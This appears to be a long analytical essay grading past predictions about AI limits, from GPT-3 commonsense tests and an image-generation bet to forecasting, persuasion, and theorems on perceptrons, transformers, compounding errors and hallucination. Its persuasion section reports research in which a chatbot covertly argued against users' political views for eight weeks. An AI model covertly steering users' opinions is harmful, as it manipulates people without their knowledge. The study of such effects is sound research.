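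In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 runs of their test questions, which they marked as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. A colleague ran the questions for them, mostly at two settings each, because OpenAI hadn't given them access. They wrote that they had first tried candidate questions on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, discarded the ones it answered sensibly, and kept no record of the discards.

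The 45% success rate can't show how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general, because the published list would look much the same whether GPT-3 had answered one question in ten correctly or nine in ten. Marcus and Davis themselves called the numbers "essentially meaningless" and discouraged people from measuring progress with them. The list does prove that GPT-3 could fail badly on easy questions, although some of the marking was harsh. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

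In June 2022, Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on 15 of the failed questions in *My Bet*. For each of the older questions, he also tried a similar one, to check that OpenAI hadn't just patched the model's answers to the published wording. Within days, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their whole list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*.

| Model and tester | Questions | Right |
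|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, Marcus and Davis | Whole list, 157 runs | 45% |
| GPT-3 in 2022, Alexander | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-3 in 2022, Alexander | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 |
| GPT-3 in 2022, Davis and Marcus | Whole list, 80 runs | 50% |

Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander's method could detect improvement but not deterioration, and some answers did get worse. For example, when six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 model gave the correct answer of seven, while the 2022 model answered five.

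Chance makes this bias worse, because GPT-3 picked its words partly at random. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would fail about 40 of 80 questions, then pass about 20 of those 40 on a retest. Half the failures would seem fixed, even though the model hadn't changed. In the actual test, the gain on the whole list was five percentage points, and samples of this size can easily differ by seven through luck. Davis and Marcus did notice that the answers had become less bizarre and the mistakes subtler, changes that a strict pass mark doesn't record.

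GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's questions correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong. Readers objected that such well-known questions were almost certainly in its training data. The poster had reworded a couple of them and found no difference, and another reader pointed out that most web pages quoting the questions also quote GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying from them wouldn't obviously help. Both replies are reasonable, but a couple of rewordings is a small sample, and the test left out most of the GPT-3 list.

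### Does fixing the examples fix the fault?

Marcus thought all this was irrelevant. He argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that what mattered was whether the same kinds of failure kept turning up, and he saw no sign that the underlying fault, the lack of any model of how the world works, had gone away. He offered to bet Alexander that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would still find lots of failures in physical, causal and temporal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty.

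Marcus is right that 15 correct answers don't establish common sense. But his claim of "lots of examples" can stay true even if a model improves greatly. If the failure rate on such questions fell from 50% to 1%, two people trying 500 questions in a day would find about 250 failures in the old model and five in the new one, and five are enough for an article. Marcus allowed that there might be fewer howlers per attempt, but he didn't say what rate would make him give up the claim. A gradeable version would need a set method for writing new questions of each kind and a failure rate below which the claim would count as wrong.

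Alexander disputed the premise that a system that makes silly mistakes must be missing a mental component. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody concludes that a five-year-old lacks a mental component that adults have, so GPT-3's mistakes can't show that it lacks one either. One child is a very small sample, and similar scores can have different causes, but the argument does show that silly mistakes alone don't prove a component is missing.

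He then attached probabilities to dated claims, which Marcus hadn't done. He gave a 97% chance that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus agreed was significantly better than those of 2022, and a 66% chance that there would be one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive with no further change of paradigm. Marcus wrote in March 2023 that there was "zero doubt" GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, so the 97% claim came true early, unless a strict grader requires Marcus to have said "significantly" better.

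Later models are also weak evidence about Marcus's original target, a large network trained only on text. He had made an exception for networks combined with symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules, and a chatbot that writes and runs code is arguably one of those. His record on the 2024 predictions and in the larger claims dataset also depends heavily on how the claims were worded.

### The fox wearing lipstick

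The argument about pictures began the same month. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often attached a property to the wrong thing. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole with the relations the prompt describes.

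Alexander expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the failure went to the heart of the issue, since it came from the lack of an internal world model, and that truly solving it looked "AI-complete", which means as hard as building general intelligence. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms they agreed:

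1. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator that either could get access to, with Alexander choosing which.
2. The prompts were a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth; an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert; an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick; and, in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.
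3. The generator would make ten images for each. A prompt counted if at least one of the ten was correct in every particular.
4. Alexander needed three prompts out of five. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

The pictures could show robots instead of people because some generators refused to draw humans. Alexander says the stake was $100, but Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later judged some of the pictures, said it was $3,000.

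Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* because he thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. His readers disagreed so strongly that Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his professional labellers to judge the images. They accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

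| Images from | Generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Some optimistic forecasts failed. Metaculus asked in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) whether Chen would declare the bet won that year, and the community gave this a 90% chance. Chen ruled in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that it hadn't been won, so the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.81. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine out of ten images but couldn't put a bell on a tail. Judges also tested generators differently. A reader who posted *Checking in on Scott's composition image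 bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four prompts, one more than Alexander did.

The one-in-ten rule was so generous that a generator that drew each scene correctly only 7% of the time would have had about an even chance of winning the bet. Its chance of getting at least one image in ten right would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%, for each prompt, and its chance of passing the required three or more prompts out of five would be about 53%. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first attempt, which is far better evidence than the terms required. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

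Alexander won the bet, but two of his forecasts failed. The "few months" he predicted became two and a half years by his own grading. He also predicted that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and solved all these problems, but the real DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. GPT-4o passed them all, but it generates images with the same network that handles its text, whereas the DALL-E systems were separate image models, so its success doesn't show that size alone was enough.

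Alexander's win doesn't show that image generators have mastered compositionality, although he had described the bet in those terms. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won on the terms of the bet. He objected that companies can train on prompts that have been public for three years, and that success on five of them doesn't prove a general skill. He asked GPT-4o for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had reported a similar failure on a prompt involving a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper headline. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

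Vitor's claim fares worst. He had offered to bet on it, and a system that nobody regards as generally intelligent did the task. He could still say that this wasn't "truly" solving the problem, but the bet's terms didn't include that exception. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Including a date improves on his earlier predictions, but this one still needs a numerical threshold for "easy".

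### Ceilings on forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They apply this "particularly" to teams of humans "and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

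Their reason is what they call irreducible error. Some events are so much a matter of chance that nobody can forecast them well, and they think trained people are already close to the limit. Rewriting the expected Brier score, with *q* again as the true chance and *p* as the forecast, makes the idea precise:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21, and being ten percentage points off adds only 0.01, so real differences in skill can look tiny. But *q* depends on what a forecaster could know. Someone with better information has a different *q* and a lower minimum expected score, so the scores alone can't show that people have reached the limit.

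Some evidence suggests that the floor on forecasting error is lower in world affairs than in sport. Alexander, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, notes that good sports forecasts beat a flat 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters, mostly answering geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. A flat guess scores 0.25, so the professionals still have an error of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that could be removed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a similar point about biology. Human methods of predicting protein structures had levelled off at around 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the plateau was due to the limits of the human researchers rather than the problem itself.

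Neither prediction has a date, so both are right-censored. Neither has a probability, although Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing their median outcome. They also don't say how large a margin would be meaningful.

AI has come close to matching the best human forecasters. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a season-long contest of about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's bot is a language model inside a program that guides it through research and divides up the work. A plainer bot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is a less impressive result.

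Luck has a large effect on rankings over fifty questions. Midway through the summer Cup, which ran into September, Preseen's bot had dropped to 40th, and only two of the spring's top ten humans were still in the top ten. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that Cup and a 95% chance that one would win some Cup before 2030. A single win would be weak evidence about the limit of bots' forecasting ability, because the more bots enter, the more likely it is that one wins by luck.

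Professionals remain ahead over longer runs. Alexander extends the trend to July 2026, adds an allowance for research programs like Preseen's, and estimates that the best AI scores about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the professionals 36. Bots gain about 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up around the start of 2027. He thinks the bots may already be slightly better in finance, where one has won a Metaculus tournament outright, but the prediction doesn't cover finance.

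ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuous test of AI forecasters, points to a smaller gap. In October 2025 the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. If the superforecasters' numbers had been the true probabilities, the model's forecasts would typically have been off by 14 percentage points. By July 2026 the Institute was reporting that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In its panel survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

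Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the July result means. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific:

- The human scores come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. AI systems now answer different questions, and a statistical adjustment has to bridge the difference.
- Many questions, such as whether July will be the warmest on record, reward access to data more than judgement.
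- Models may be copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

The *Financial Times* ran a small test comparing an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, but it had relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%.

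Good Judgment quotes a superforecaster on the panel who raised a further problem. Several AI systems are tested on the benchmark every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human mark by chance. None of this proves that people are still better. But only an AI that meaningfully outperformed a team with tools would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, and matching individuals who worked alone two years earlier falls far short of that.

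The evidence on persuasion is more damaging to them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups are trained humans, and the margin is meaningful. It is harder to say whether the donors acted against their own self-interest. They ended up with less money, but people often give to charity gladly and don't regret it.

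Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence on 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against the user's view whenever a certain economic policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The contrast suggests that AI persuades by making a case, and is much less persuasive when it has to hide that case. However, the experiment measured opinions rather than the acts that the prediction is about.

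| Claim | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained individuals at geopolitical forecasting | Still standing, with the gap closing |
| The same against teams with simple tools | Untested in a direct contest |
| AI will not out-persuade trained people at all (broader than the essay's claim) | Failed |
| AI will not do so where people must act against their self-interest | In doubt if donations count, otherwise untested |

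*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions on these subjects as already false or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. Even if the essay's prediction about forecasting holds, it might not tell us much about AI in general. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to far exceed people at most things but perhaps not at forecasting, and compares the test to Candy Land, a children's board game decided entirely by luck. If that is right, a limit on how well AI can forecast elections would reflect how unpredictable elections are rather than a weakness in AI.

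### Aaronson and Hofstadter change their minds

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said in a 2009 conversation with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI*, written in late 2023, he says he was wrong not to take seriously the chance of a dramatic change within a decade.

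He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but he now says he demanded proof only from people who predicted great change. That was inconsistent with being "uncertain in the exponent", his own phrase. One way to be uncertain in the exponent is to consider waits of 1–10 years, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 equally likely. This gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within ten years, so someone who held that view in 2009 would have thought a great deal about the next decade.

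He also went wrong by deferring to experts. In 2014 he thought of building a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it and assumed they had a good reason. Misha Belkin, a machine-learning researcher, commented under the post that the learning theory of 2010 had suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Davis, Marcus's co-author, added that he hadn't seen the boom coming even in 2019, and that around 1988 he had been perfectly confident that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, because he hadn't realised how far bandwidth could grow.

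Yudkowsky was closer on timing but wrong about how AI would advance. Aaronson points out that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and had not foreseen how much enlarging neural networks would achieve.

Alexander recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, predicted that any program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but couldn't play checkers. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said he had thought machines were hundreds of years from rivalling human thought, and that their recent progress had shaken his core beliefs. He had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because he had based his account of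 the mind on loops.

He may have conceded too much. Signals run one way within a single step, but each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input, so the whole process loops. Perhaps thought needs feedback, as he believed, and his mistake was to assume that only an elaborate design could supply it.

Other sceptics have changed their views less. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. He still doubted that this was a path to omniscience, citing as evidence that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. That evidence concerned one product in 2022 and was soon out of date.

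### Carlini's readers and their 90% intervals

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, also changed his mind about language models. From 2018 to 2021 he regarded them as toys, because he thought that training a model to predict the next word could never yield more than a few coherent paragraphs. In November 2024 he invited readers of his website to record their own predictions (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). They answered 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, and on many of them gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

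Carlini could show that readers' ranges were too narrow without waiting for 2027, by counting how many ranges included each possible answer. If three people say 10–30, 40–60 and 70–90, no outcome can make more than one of them right. One of his questions asked what percentage of human entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half the readers could be right whatever the result, even though any of them could have guaranteed being right by answering 0–100.

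Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought language models would never be useful. A single question would be weak evidence, because everyone in a well-calibrated group can miss the same surprise. His readers are volunteers with an interest in the subject, and there is no obvious reason the general public would do better.

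A range of 0–100 is always right but gives no information. Statisticians use an interval score that penalises ranges both for being wide and for missing the truth. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, and lower is better. If the best AI beats 99% of entrants, a reader who said 80–90 scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, one who said 0–100 scores 100, and one who said 50–100 scores 50.

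Carlini (2025) gives a wide range of outcomes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written a week before he joined Anthropic. He thinks that within five years language models might outdo experts at most economically useful mental work, or might only get cheaper and somewhat better. He still believes that something fundamental will stop their exponential growth, but admits that he has no idea what, and that models have passed every limit he might once have set. He offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of tasks that people find trivial and that no model would solve in the next year or two. He put the chance that models would solve such a set in that time at about 70%.

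## Theoretical arguments for a limit

Carlini expects something fundamental to stop language models but can't name it. Other researchers have proposed candidates, and some of them come with a mathematical proof. Their arguments usually run like this:

1. A theorem or formula shows that no system of a precisely defined kind can do a certain task.
2. Future AI systems will be of that kind, and the work people want from them requires that task.
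3. Therefore future AI systems won't be able to do the work.

Step 2, the bridging premise, concerns what engineers will build and what jobs require, so a proof of step 1 does not support it. Step 2 may be false because somebody builds a different kind of system, perhaps just by adding a memory or a tool to the old one. It may also be false because the theorem's task is much harder than the job. Many theorems concern perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length, which most jobs don't require.

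Publishing a theorem may even hasten the first kind of failure, because its assumptions list features that an engineer could change. If there is a 30% chance each year that someone finds a practical way around one of them, the chance that they all still hold after five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even if the proof is sound.

### Parity, connectedness and perceptrons

The best-known case concerns an early kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out what such machines could and couldn't compute. A perceptron looks at a picture made of black and white points and answers a yes-or-no question about it:

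1. Each of many detectors looks at some of the points and gives a 1 or a 0.
2. The machine multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products.
3. It answers yes if the total is above a threshold.

Training changes a perceptron's weights and threshold but not its detectors. If a detector took input from the whole picture, it could compute the answer by itself, and the rest of the machine would be unnecessary. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what a perceptron could do when each detector took input from only a few points or a small patch.

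Some questions are easy. A figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, if no white point lies on a straight line between two black ones, so detectors that look at three points each can check for convexity in a picture of any size.

Parity, meaning whether the number of black points is odd, is much harder to compute. Suppose there are only two points, each with its own detector. The detectors have weights *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*.

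- With no black points, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
- With one black point, the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- With two black points, the answer must be no, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

A perceptron adds up the weighted outputs of its detectors and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it must output 1 only when a two-point picture has an odd number of black points, and each detector covers a single point. If the black points add *a* and *b* to the total, and white points add nothing, then *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*, *t* can't be negative, and *a* + *b* must not exceed *t*. This is impossible, because two numbers greater than a non-negative *t* have a sum greater than *t*. A detector that covers both points removes the problem, but Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity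 for larger pictures only if at least one detector covers the whole picture.

A similar argument applies to connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose a figure has three long parallel bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar.

| Left link | Right link | One piece? |
|---|---|---|
| To the top | To the top | No |
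| To the bottom | To the top | Yes |
| To the top | To the bottom | Yes |
| To the bottom | To the bottom | No |

If each detector covers only a small patch, none covers both ends, so moving the left link changes the total by the same amount wherever the right link is. Starting from the first row, moving either link alone must lift the total above the threshold. Moving both lifts it further, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes in the last row. Detectors that can take input from scattered points do only a little better. For a picture of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, some detectors must each take input from many hundreds of points.

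All of this is still true, but researchers already knew that networks with more layers of adjustable units could in principle compute parity, connectedness or anything else. Nobody knew how to train them well, and on this point Minsky and Papert offered only a hunch. In a passage of the book that Quotewise reproduces, they mention "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and say that explaining or rejecting it is an important research problem. In a 1971 report to their funders, they wrote more bluntly that they believed such networks could do little more than a simple perceptron.

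Minsky and Papert wrongly suspected in *Perceptrons* (1969) that adding layers would not overcome the limits of one-layer neural networks. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) describes an experiment from the neural-network revival of the 1980s in which a network with an extra layer learned two-point parity after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, a pace Papert found laborious. He conceded that people had taken *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He also conceded that the book had misled them by suggesting that one-layer machines were the heart of the field. In an expanded edition that same year, he and Minsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors, would fail to scale up, but developers now train every large language model that way.

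Minsky and Papert explicitly called their view a hunch in 1969, so readers bear much of the blame for the stronger claim. They even remarked in the introduction that the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims in early computing had, on balance, been wrong more than the enthusiasts.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

*Perceptrons* also shows that a small program can test for connectedness while moving around the picture one step at a time and remembering only two locations. The difficulty came from doing all the work at once, and the same difficulty has come up again with modern language models.

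Nearly all of these models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer updates the values for every token at the same time, using the values of other tokens. This parallel design is what makes training on enormous amounts of text practical. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that it has a cost. They considered a transformer that reads its input and answers immediately, and showed that a certain kind of circuit can imitate it:

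- The circuit consists of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least, or at most, some number of its inputs are 1.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
- The number of layers of gates stays the same however long the input is.

Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical use.

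Working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of swaps is a simple task that probably lies outside TC⁰. With up to four cups, the shallow circuits in TC⁰ can handle a list of any length. With five, complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can, but they haven't proved it, so impossibility claims in this area depend on a conjecture as well as a theorem.

The theorem also applies only when lists can be arbitrarily long. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, handling 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 60-layer model could in principle handle 2³⁰ swaps, about a billion. Training might never produce that method, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results concern exact answers on large enough inputs. The theorem also can't explain why chatbots miscount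 letters, since threshold gates work by counting.

A model that writes as it goes has a much easier method:

| Swap these positions | Arrangement written down |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 5 | C A E D B |
| 1 and 2 | A C E D B |

Each line depends only on the line before and one swap, so the work per line stays the same however long the list is. Together, the lines form a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens the model writes before it answers an input of *n* tokens.

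| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best, and nothing that needs more than a tiny working memory |
| Proportional to *n* | Every task that, like the cups, involves stepping through a fixed set of states |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

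In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, performing one machine step for each token it writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains in its overview of the field that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens it writes. These positive results also need a bridging premise to apply to real models, because they use an idealised transformer and show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

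In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that the limitations that come with parallelism might be an inherent weakness of building ever-larger models. This depends on the models answering immediately. They noted that a model which conditions on its own previous output "would violate our formal setup", and every chatbot conditions on its previous output with each word it writes. Researchers had been giving transformers a written scratchpad since 2021. The argument was therefore flawed from the start as a forecast about language models in general, though it has held up well as a theorem about immediate answers.

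The limit also still matters in practice, because a voice assistant that must reply within a fraction of a second can't write thousands of tokens first. Some problems also need long chains. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links uses a number of tokens that grows with the square of the input, so an input of 1,000 tokens could require about a million. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* cites proofs that several natural problems have a minimum chain length, which prompting can't reduce.

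Besides having a model write out its reasoning, a developer can give it more steps by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped transformers can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more than chain of thought when the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

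### LeCun's compounding errors

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made this an objection to all models that write one token at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the argument in its familiar form: if each token is wrong with probability *e*, then *n* tokens are all correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The numbers fall quickly, but they are very sensitive to repair. If the model or a tool catches and fixes a share *r* of the errors, the rate that matters is *e*(1 − *r*). With *e* at 1%:

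| Steps | No errors repaired | 95% repaired | 99.5% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, the error rate is constant, a single error ruins the result and nothing repairs it. Even if all of this is true, there is no fixed limit. Success drops to 50% after about 0.69/*e* steps, where *e* is the error rate per step. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. To forecast a limit, one must also assume that the error rate will stop falling, and nothing in the formula supports that assumption.

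*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the argument that models can't repair their mistakes. A model can't take back a token once it has written it, so an early mistake may spread through all the reasoning that follows. This is a real weakness, but a model can still write that an earlier line was wrong and redo it. The paper proposes a remedy, a training method called erasable reinforcement learning, so it treats the "curse" as something developers can fix.

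*Beyond Exponential Decay* challenges the assumption that errors are independent. Each token a transformer produces depends on its earlier output, so the chance of an error does too, and in some published examples the error rate falls at certain points in a sequence. The paper also separates tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text, which can greatly change the estimate. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens carry a real risk of error, at 1% each, the chance of getting everything right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

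Dependence between errors can also make accuracy worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on long, repetitive tasks in which every step has one right answer. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short sequences and then collapsed around a certain length, whereas independent errors would have produced a smooth decline. Four formulas for such a collapse fitted the 19 accuracy curves about equally well, and all fitted far better than LeCun's formula.

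Suppose, for example, that a model's chance of making an error starts at 0.01% and grows by 1% of itself at each step. It would have a 98% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error, a 59% chance of getting through 400 and a 2% chance of getting through 600. With a constant error rate of 0.01%, it would have a 94% chance of getting through 600 steps.

Repetitive exercises are a poor guide to long projects, though, because a project usually offers ways to check the work. In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. If such a task takes 1,000 steps, the rate of uncorrected errors is about 0.02% per step.

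A more extreme case is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, as Techno-Science reported. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrepaired error, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so they can be fixed before release.

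The argument from compounding errors assumes that errors go unrepaired, which is false wherever an easy and reliable check exists. The assumption is more plausible for work without such a check, such as a long business plan, where the model may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it. The argument is a good reason to ask how a system checks its work, but it is weak evidence that long tasks will stay out of reach.

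### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several papers prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate, but they differ a good deal in what they count as a hallucination.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer and some computer program could produce all the correct answers. In their definition, a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different answer. The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets:

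1. List the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and list all possible questions.
2. Put the first question to the first model on the list, the second question to the second model, and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than what that model answered.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

A small change to step 3 makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

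Step 3 sets the correct answers after the models have responded, which limits what the theorem shows. It proves that no model can be right in every imaginable world, but it doesn't identify any question about chemistry or law that models must get wrong. A model can't avoid the result by saying "I don't know", because that counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be the one correct answer. Adding tools doesn't help either, since a model joined to a search engine and a calculator is just a larger program. The theorem also applies to calculators on their own, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate them.

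Drawing practical advice from the result is therefore risky. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers that outside aids, such as document lookup, are indispensable because a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations. Looking things up is often sensible, but the theorem can't be the reason, because it also applies to models that look things up.

Xu and colleagues extend their result to real systems by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. Their conclusion applies to models used as general problem solvers, which would have to solve every problem a program could solve, and nobody needs a model to do that. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states the reply in its title. The two claims are compatible. For example, a model that answered every question of up to a million characters correctly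 and every longer one incorrectly would hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would notice.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often language models make errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from a pattern. Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing estimates how often the next item will be new from the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%. A model that faithfully imitates the text should therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and it can only guess those dates.

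*Innovation* (2026) states two restrictions in this framework. The model generates text without a prompt, and a "fact" is whatever the source documents contain. If a model trained on Wikipedia produces a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia, it counts as a hallucination.

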